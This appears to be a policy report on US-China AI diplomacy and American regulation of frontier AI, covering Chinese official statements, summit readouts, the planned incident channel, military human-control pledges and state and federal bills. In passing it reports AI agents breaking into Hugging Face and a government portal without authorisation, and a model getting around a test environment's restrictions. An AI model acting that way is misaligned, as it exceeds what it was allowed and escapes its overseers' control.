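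The remedies Qing Yuan proposes in a second extract on the journal's website are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan says governments should share tools for detecting risks, give developing countries computing power and training, and build systems for monitoring and emergency response. They should also draw safety red lines that nobody may cross (不可逾越的安全红线), though Qing Yuan doesn't say what they are. No country should force its own model of regulation on another. Because full agreement is unlikely soon, governments should begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

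Qing Yuan does not ask anyone to slow down. The essay calls for governance to catch up with technology, and for industry to have reasonable room to experiment in the meantime. Its proposal to start with disaster relief suggests that Qing Yuan does not see human extinction as a near-term prospect. Starting there is still sensible in one respect, since officials who have never worked together may need practice on easier problems, but the essay gives no timetable for moving on to the hard ones.

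Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs, who reports his view, adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own opinion and see no shift in policy. Both readings are probably right. The regulator's experts had written of threats to human survival a year earlier, and the essay's recommendations largely restate what Xi said in July. But the Party's own journal has now told Party officials that AI might threaten human survival, which is new. Its editors evidently stood by the sentence, because they reprinted it unchanged eleven days later, after Xi and Trump had met. A real change of policy would more likely appear as a Central Committee or State Council document ordering a ministry or company to do something differently.

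### A "Cold War script"

Two months before that essay, Chinese state media had responded with contempt to a similar warning. On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his call for a slowdown, Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) accused America's "tech right" of presenting a "Cold War script". It conceded that the proposal looked like a call for "anti-involution" (反内卷), the Chinese government's slogan against ruinous competition between companies, but called this a disguise.

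The Global Times followed with its editorial about a "Cold War playbook", calling Amodei's plan "hypocritical and short-sighted". It argued that the plan's true aim was to hold back China's AI and exclude China from global governance. It added that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", The Straits Times reported. The Global Times was attacking Amodei's motives and his remedy, and it used the danger he had described as an argument against him.

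Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) sets out the paper's evidence more fully. Its reporters acknowledged "legitimate safety concerns around AI", but pointed out that the companies asking for a slowdown were speeding up. Anthropic had agreed to pay two suppliers of computing power $35 billion and $45 billion, and OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. The reporters also quoted David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who had made a similar criticism, calling the proposal regulatory capture.

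The Chinese government's own response was more restrained. Asked about Amodei on 14 September, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance. The question was about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger US national security. Amodei had written that such a lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Chinese expert called that claim "hostile" and "groundless". Guo was objecting to fear of China, and his answer does not show whether the ministry fears AI, although Thorbecke takes this kind of language as a dismissal of warnings about AI.

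State Security Minister Chen Yixin, whose ministry runs Chinese espionage and counter-intelligence, warned of a different danger in a government publication on 13 September. He said advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, and he wanted China to strengthen all aspects of AI security. His fear is misuse, in which the models do what an American operator tells them. It closely resembles Vance's fear of Chinese-controlled AI, and it is an argument for stronger Chinese defences and against restraint.

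### Accepting the risk, distrusting the messenger

Chinese officials can, without contradicting themselves, believe that AI might escape control, doubt that Anthropic is sincere, and reject the measures it recommends. Amodei made it easy to hold all three views by pairing his appeal for Chinese cooperation with a call for chip controls.

In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (Zheng, 2026), the Chinese scholar Zheng Youde separates the facts in the dispute from judgements about risk and choices of policy. It is an observed fact that models have broken out of tests and entered other people's systems. Whether they will do so again, and with what harm, is a judgement about risk. Whether to pause research is a policy choice that neither the fact nor the judgement settles. Zheng finds it suspicious that the companies giving the warnings have kept developing frontier models, and thinks they may be using safety to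 strengthen their position. But he also criticises Trump and Sacks for dismissing researchers' warnings. He rejects a general pause and recommends that China and the US compare tests and share warnings of serious incidents, while keeping model weights and trade secrets to themselves.

Much of the distrust predates Amodei's essay. Three days before it appeared, Hu Xijin, a nationalist commentator and former editor of the Global Times, listed recent grievances in *胡锡进：美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲* (Hu, 2026). Three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their answers. The CIA's deputy director had announced more spying on China and, by Hu's account, treated private Chinese technology companies as legitimate targets. The week before, a Washington think tank had suggested that the United States consider striking Chinese data centres if China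 was about to reach human-level AI first. Hu presents these events as signs of American desperation. He concludes that readers should have no illusions that the United States would keep to rules, a view that matters for any future treaty.

Chinese writers are also suspicious of American safety measures that have nothing to do with Amodei. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. Americans presented these restrictions as caution. *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* (Hu Dingkun, 2026), a commentary in the science ministry's newspaper, describes them as "America First", a way to keep the best tools at home, but ends by asking the two countries to manage AI's risks together.

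The chip controls explain why Beijing rejected Amodei's plan, but they don't fully explain why it has offered no alternative. If they were the only objection, Chinese officials could have proposed a slowdown without them, which would have embarrassed Washington and committed China to nothing unless the Americans accepted. They have not, most likely because they want faster development for its own sake, as the framework's "first priority" suggests.

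### Scientists and companies

Some Chinese scientists go further than their government. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. On 9 January 2026 the People's Daily printed a dialogue on superintelligence between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads a safety institute in Beijing. Zeng argued that today's main method of teaching models human values, in which people rate the models' answers, will probably fail with superintelligence. He said that even small differences between its goals and human values could become catastrophic. In the English version, *Superintelligence development* (Jin, 2026), he said it was "better to slow down a bit" and build a foundation for safety.

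Zeng's advice comes closer to Amodei's position than anything else in these Chinese publications, and it appeared eight months earlier. China Daily, which supplied the English text, noted that the views were not necessarily its own. The Party's main newspaper printed an argument for slowing down, but no Chinese leader has adopted it.

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, a team at Tsinghua proposed a way to predict when a model will go out of control. The technology site Synced described the method in *AI失控能否被提前观测？* (2026).

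Company leaders are less worried, or at least less willing to say so. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks", he said, though he acknowledged a need for balance. His doubt is already out of date, because in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British AI Security Institute test environment, as The Straits Times noted. DeepSeek appears to take such behaviour seriously. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent paper warning that agents' conduct can be "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke.

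Chinese companies are also openly pursuing the technology that worries the regulators. Alibaba publicly embraced the goal of superintelligence in 2025, according to an NBC News article described in CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now expect AI to match humans but don't yet expect it to far surpass them. If so, they would naturally see self-training as a way to save labour and have little reason to see it as the start of an intelligence explosion. Framework 3.0 calls for vigilance about this trend, but it is only guidance, so Zhipu is free to continue.

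## What have the two governments agreed with each other?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of AI, to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They have signed no treaty on AI, and none of their agreements limits how powerful a model either country may build. American officials claim that Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026, but China's published account of the meeting does not support that claim.

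The two governments rarely issue a joint text. Each publishes its own account of a meeting, called a readout, and leaves out what it doesn't want to publicize. A commitment that appears in both readouts is fairly safe to treat as agreed. If only one government reports it, the other may have understood something different or agreed to less.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It covered the technology's risks, global governance and other issues of mutual concern, according to Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026).

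Both sides called the talks "constructive", according to *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) in China Daily. The Americans objected to Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments announced no commitments.

That August, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing. The Chinese press release suggested there would be a second round of AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but Biden left office before one took place. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that the Geneva meeting stalled. They advise both countries to send technical experts as well as senior officials next time.

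The one firm result of the Biden years came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" at a summit in Lima. They also called for prudence in developing military AI. Both countries included the pledge in their readouts. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, so only China's commitment was new.

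The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still interpret the radar data that warns of an attack, or draft the options a president would have only minutes to choose from. The leaders didn't define human control or provide any way to verify it. Even so, letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons is the only specific use of AI that both governments have publicly ruled out.

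### A year of trade talks

Official contact on AI lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025. By April the two countries had placed tariffs of more than 100% on each other's goods, and their officials spent the rest of the year negotiating over trade. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) describes a deal on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths, semiconductor companies and access to China's market. Xi named AI as one of several fields in which the countries might cooperate, but he and Trump did not arrange talks on it.

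In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI. The trade talks' one lasting effect on AI diplomacy was to put Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in regular contact. The two later took charge of AI as well.

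### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards Bessent ranked future talks on "AI protocols" among the trip's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

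The two sides presented it differently. Bessent had talked in Beijing about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Guo said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance, but did not mention any specific danger.

Four months passed before they held a session. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials were planning the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency. It took place on 20 September in New York, during a round of trade negotiations. He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence. CCTV News reported that China's Commerce Ministry later described it as the first AI dialogue within the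 trade mechanism, with He Lifeng and Bessent as the lead officials.

This arrangement has an advantage over Geneva because both men answer directly to their leaders. But the same people are also bargaining over tariffs and chips, so either side may be tempted to hold back safety cooperation until it gets something in return. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended a modest exchange of technical practices, with export controls not up for negotiation.

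### Two versions of the Washington agreement

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September and held talks with Trump at the White House on the 24th. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese account is Xinhua's eight-point list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table compares their content on AI, using the American wording as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

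| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it. | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it. |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
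| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Word for the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence". | No such item |

Apart from the name, the two versions are so close that officials almost certainly negotiated the wording together. They didn't do this on Iran, where the White House reported an agreement that the country can never have a nuclear weapon, whereas the Chinese version was that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one.

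The two accounts differ slightly on timing. The White House treated the dialogue as already existing, perhaps counting the New York session four days earlier. Its phrase "by November" also allowed an earlier meeting, while the Chinese text specified the month. Both governments wrote only that they had agreed to establish the incident channel.

The two governments disagree about the name. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence". China published no such commitment, and its officials didn't act as though they had made one. Three days after the Chinese list came out, a spokesperson still offered to maintain exchanges through the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Xi may have agreed out of courtesy in conversation, or the White House may have taken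 his silence for consent.

This could matter in practice, because Trump left American regulators to define "super intelligence". If they chose a narrow definition, American officials might have to warn China about fewer kinds of incident than they expected China to report to them. The episode is also a reason for caution about later American claims, since the White House had announced a shared commitment that China neither published nor followed.

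Xi emphasized misuse in Washington, telling Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

According to the Chinese account of the visit, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments are speeding up work on it. The memorandum is separate from the AI incident channel, although either might reasonably be used for an accident with an autonomous weapon.

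### What the incident channel is for

Bessent gave the fullest public explanation of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The channel would let each country alert the other directly to serious incidents. His remarks, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), also included a warning to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences.

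*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect a US attack. Had the same agent entered a Chinese ministry's computers, officials in Beijing might well have mistaken it for American espionage and retaliated. A prompt call from Washington could at least have given them another explanation, though they might not have believed it.

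After the September session, Bessent told CNBC that he wanted the two sides to start working on protocols for the main AI risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors in cyberspace. He blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in, and said the laboratories had to answer for their own conduct and could slow their research at any time. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) reported the interview in Chinese.

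The practical arrangements are still largely unknown. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for an alert, or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. No public statement shows that the channel is running.

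Officials also can't report incidents they don't know about. OpenAI took days to notice the attack on Hugging Face, and until then the US government could not have learned of it from the company. A useful channel therefore needs domestic rules requiring developers to report incidents quickly. It also needs a shared definition of "serious", or each government can decide that its own embarrassments fall below the threshold. Officials will often be tempted to wait, because a warning might reveal a weakness in a leading company's product or the existence of a secret system.

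### Is it like the nuclear hotline?

Berkowitz noted that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was in fact a teleprinter link. Messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and in June 1963 the US and Soviet governments signed a memorandum that specified teleprinters, cable routes and a backup radio link. The line opened that August. Operators on both sides tested it around the clock, and the two countries' leaders used it during the Middle East war of 1967.

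The AI channel has nothing comparable yet, at least in public. Its task is also harder in one respect, because the hotline mostly let leaders discuss a crisis both could already see, while an incident channel works only if one government voluntarily discloses an incident the other may not have discovered.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is therefore a closer precedent. It legally obliged each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The AI channel so far has no stated trigger and creates no legal duty.

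China's record with such lines is mixed. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, who declined. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a more routine model, the two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea under a 1998 agreement. They argue that such contacts last when officials meet on a schedule, keep to a narrow subject and see some practical benefit.

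But in August 2022 China called off a round of those talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House. They resumed only in 2024. Beijing has tended to cut off contact as a penalty when relations worsen, which is also when a warning would be most useful. Staffing the channel with technical specialists who keep talking through political quarrels might reduce this problem, though either leader could still order them to stop.

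### Did the November exchange happen?

What the two governments have agreed depends on what they meant by an "exchange". In September Bessent said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI's risks and how to communicate about incidents. In a speech on 10 November he said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

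Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. In September, the Korean news agency Yonhap had guessed, in a report published by the Korea Times, that the "next exchange" meant this meeting. If so, the exchange took place on time. According to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not discussed how to define it.

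There is no public sign that officials met separately to work through the details. The Chinese account of the summit does not mention the dialogue. Five days after the summit, the Chinese news outlet Caixin published Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, with a caption that still described the next exchange as "set for November". Officials may have met quietly, as they had in New York, where the public learned little more than that a discussion had taken place. But nothing Bessent promised has appeared, neither a shared test nor a list of incidents that would require a warning.

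Abiri argues that incident warnings help only after something has gone wrong, so the governments should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing would be a start, and would move the two countries from the second form of restraint, incident warnings, to the third, shared testing methods.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump made the broadest claim when he announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November. Reports of his remarks differ on how much had been settled. In RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином* (2026), he says that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, which implies that the measures did not yet exist. *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), published the evening before by News Made Clear, a minor site, reported only that both men "want to work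 together" on safety rules. BigGo Finance used the phrase "minimum guardrails". None of these reports describes a binding rule.

Bessent made a narrower claim. He told CNBC, also on 20 November, that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved at all times in "any military decisions" made by SI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip and said that competition between the two countries would not affect it. In the same interview, he described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and defended new limits on China's access to chips. AsiaOne published Reuters' report on the interview as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

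China's readout supports only the general idea behind these claims. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout presents this as Xi's advice to Trump, whereas it presents the plan to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries as a joint decision. It mentions no guardrails or military pledge, and the remarks it attributes to Trump are about Taiwan and the relationship in general.

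The omission in 2026 counts against Bessent's version, because Chinese officials did publish the nuclear pledge in 2024, which concerned a more sensitive subject. Still, a short readout can leave out things that happened, and Chinese officials may prefer to say little in public about their armed forces.

The two leaders most likely agreed aloud on the principle of the military pledge Bessent described and left the wording for later. Bessent had been to Shenzhen for the summit, and his account fits Xi's long-standing position on human control. He also spoke of competition being irrelevant "when it says that both sides agree", which suggests he was referring to a document. If one exists, publishing it would settle the question. Trump's claim of "joint guardrails" is weaker because he didn't say what they were, and he may have meant only the military pledge.

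### What the military pledge would add

If both countries accept Bessent's version, it extends the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to war in general. It could cover a missile strike, a naval blockade or a large cyberattack. Armed forces are adopting AI fastest in conventional operations, where a mistake could start a war in which leaders have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent's wording is looser than the 2024 statement, however. In 2024 the leaders said that humans must keep *control* of the decision, while Bessent said that they must be *involved*. An officer who approves a machine's recommendations without examining them might meet that standard. Bessent also narrowed the scope, from "any military decisions" to a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Selecting and killing a single target is a military decision, but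 few commanders would call it a major operation, so under the narrower rule armies could keep building drones that do this on their own.

The pledge would probably change little for the United States, because a Pentagon directive of January 2023 already required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A published commitment would be a bigger step for China, which may be one reason none has appeared in the Chinese record.

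The 2024 promise also covers only two of the countries that have nuclear weapons, and Russia isn't one of them. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached an agreement on nuclear risks. That agreement is separate from Bessent's pledge on military AI.

### The record so far

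The table lists each commitment in order. The last column uses the six forms of restraint from the first section. Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the November claims in writing.

| Date | Commitment | Who reported it | Written? | Binding? | Verifiable? | Form of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to May 2024 | Hold government talks on AI, which met once, in Geneva | Both governments | Yes, in separate readouts | No | Yes, since each side knows whether the other attends | Dialogue |
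| 16 November 2024 | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | Yes, in both readouts | No | No | Ban on a particular use |
| May 2026 | Start a new government dialogue on AI | Bessent, then China's Foreign Ministry | Yes, in a Chinese statement | No | Yes, by attendance | Dialogue |
| September 2026 | Hold regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits, the next in November | Both governments | Yes, in closely matching texts | No | Yes, by attendance | Dialogue |
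| September 2026 | Set up a channel for warnings of AI incidents | Both governments | Yes, in closely matching texts | No | In part: each side can test the line, but cannot tell what the other fails to report | Incident warnings |
| 19 November 2026 | Adopt "joint guardrails" | Trump | No known text | No | No, because the content is unknown | None that can be identified |
| 19 November 2026 | Involve humans in major military operations that use AI | Bessent | Unclear: Bessent seemed to refer to a text | No | No | Ban on a particular use, if China confirms it |

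## Would the United States accept binding limits?

The United States is unlikely to accept a binding ceiling on frontier AI while Donald Trump is president. It might accept lighter duties, such as reporting incidents or having outsiders test models before release. No federal law limits how powerful a model a company may build, and the administration has preferred voluntary commitments from companies. Some members of Congress want much stricter rules.

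### Treaties, executive agreements and statutes

A president can make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent, which takes 67 votes when all 100 attend. Neither party has held that many seats since 1967, so a treaty needs support from both. Treaties are easier to leave than to join. Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to his decision in 1979, and later presidents have left treaties the same way.

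The president can sign an executive agreement without Congress, but the next president can withdraw from it just as easily, and the agreement gives officials no new power over private companies. Congress can strengthen such an agreement by approving it by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for a temporary limit on American and Soviet missiles. A 1961 law requires either an act of Congress or a treaty before the country limits its armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Trump could therefore turn the incident channel into a legal agreement on his own, but a ceiling that covered the Pentagon's models would probably have to go through Congress.

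Congress can pass a statute without a foreign partner. A statute binds companies directly and stays in force under any president until Congress repeals it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Any agreement with China to limit training would in practice also need a US statute, because inspecting American data centres and fining their owners requires legal authority. Domestic law is therefore a fair test of American willingness to accept binding limits, though some senators might accept a limit only if China accepted the same one.

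### Federal rules since 2023

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to a binding federal rule, but it required only reports, so a company could still train a model of any size. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, to require companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them as well. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

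In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal state laws, and Congress had already declined to block them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a budget bill provision that would have banned enforcement of state AI laws for ten years.

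The administration's attitude changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. But the policy that followed was mild. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May with company executives present, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to Newsday.

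He signed a weaker version on 2 June, without a ceremony. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the order asks companies to give the government early access to their models for a voluntary review, and that it cut the review time from 90 days to 30. Google and Anthropic both welcomed the order, according to an AFP story in Aletihad (2026).

The government may have more control in practice than the order gives it, as the Commerce Department's brief ban that month on foreign access to two Anthropic models suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Companies may well wait for approval when a powerful president expects them to. But that practice can end as soon as he changes his mind,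 so another government could hardly rely on it.

The companies' September accord with Trump is also voluntary. Its six signatories, including SpaceX, promised safety standards, independent audits and protections against AI accessing systems without permission. Trump said he would create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026) judged in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the terms amounted to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

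The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some. They came from a meeting between the companies and the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December, each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

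These are real steps towards the outside scrutiny that Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company also hires its own auditor, who may be reluctant to risk losing a client.

### What California and New York require

The binding American rules on frontier AI come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must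 also report on each new frontier model when they release it, and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Developers have 15 days to tell California's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. A company that breaks its own published plan can face a penalty of up to $1 million. Its promises therefore have legal force, but it still writes them and can revise them if it explains why.

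New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature's original bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal before the law was final. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as concerned with transparency, safety plans and incident reports, and none of them limits how capable a model may be.

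Under the California and New York laws, a loss of control generally counts as a reportable incident only if somebody is hurt or something is damaged, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains in comparing them with a federal draft. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so their escape might not have qualified on that ground, though both laws also cover models that deceive their developers, which could catch some escapes. Developers therefore may not have to report some incidents, and American officials can't use the incident channel with China to warn Beijing about incidents they don't know about.

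Still, the state laws show that American politicians will regulate frontier developers over the industry's objections, and that the developers can comply without leaving. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the United States. But the Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so California can't offer China anything in return for restraint.

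### The road to three federal bills

Congress has discussed AI rules for years and passed very few. The main effort of 2026 began with the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

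On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports and license private organisations to check developers' safety work. A summary from Trahan's office (2026) listed loss of control as a reportable incident, even if nobody was injured. The Commerce Department could have suspended a dangerous model's development as well as its release. FAI, a Washington think tank, noted approvingly that the bill would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

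By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. The bill would also override state laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

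Three bills were the leading proposals by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this last point a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
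| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft, published on 2 December |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes, and no advanced model may come out without approval | Yes, including emergency orders to halt |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required for each release | Yes |
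| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

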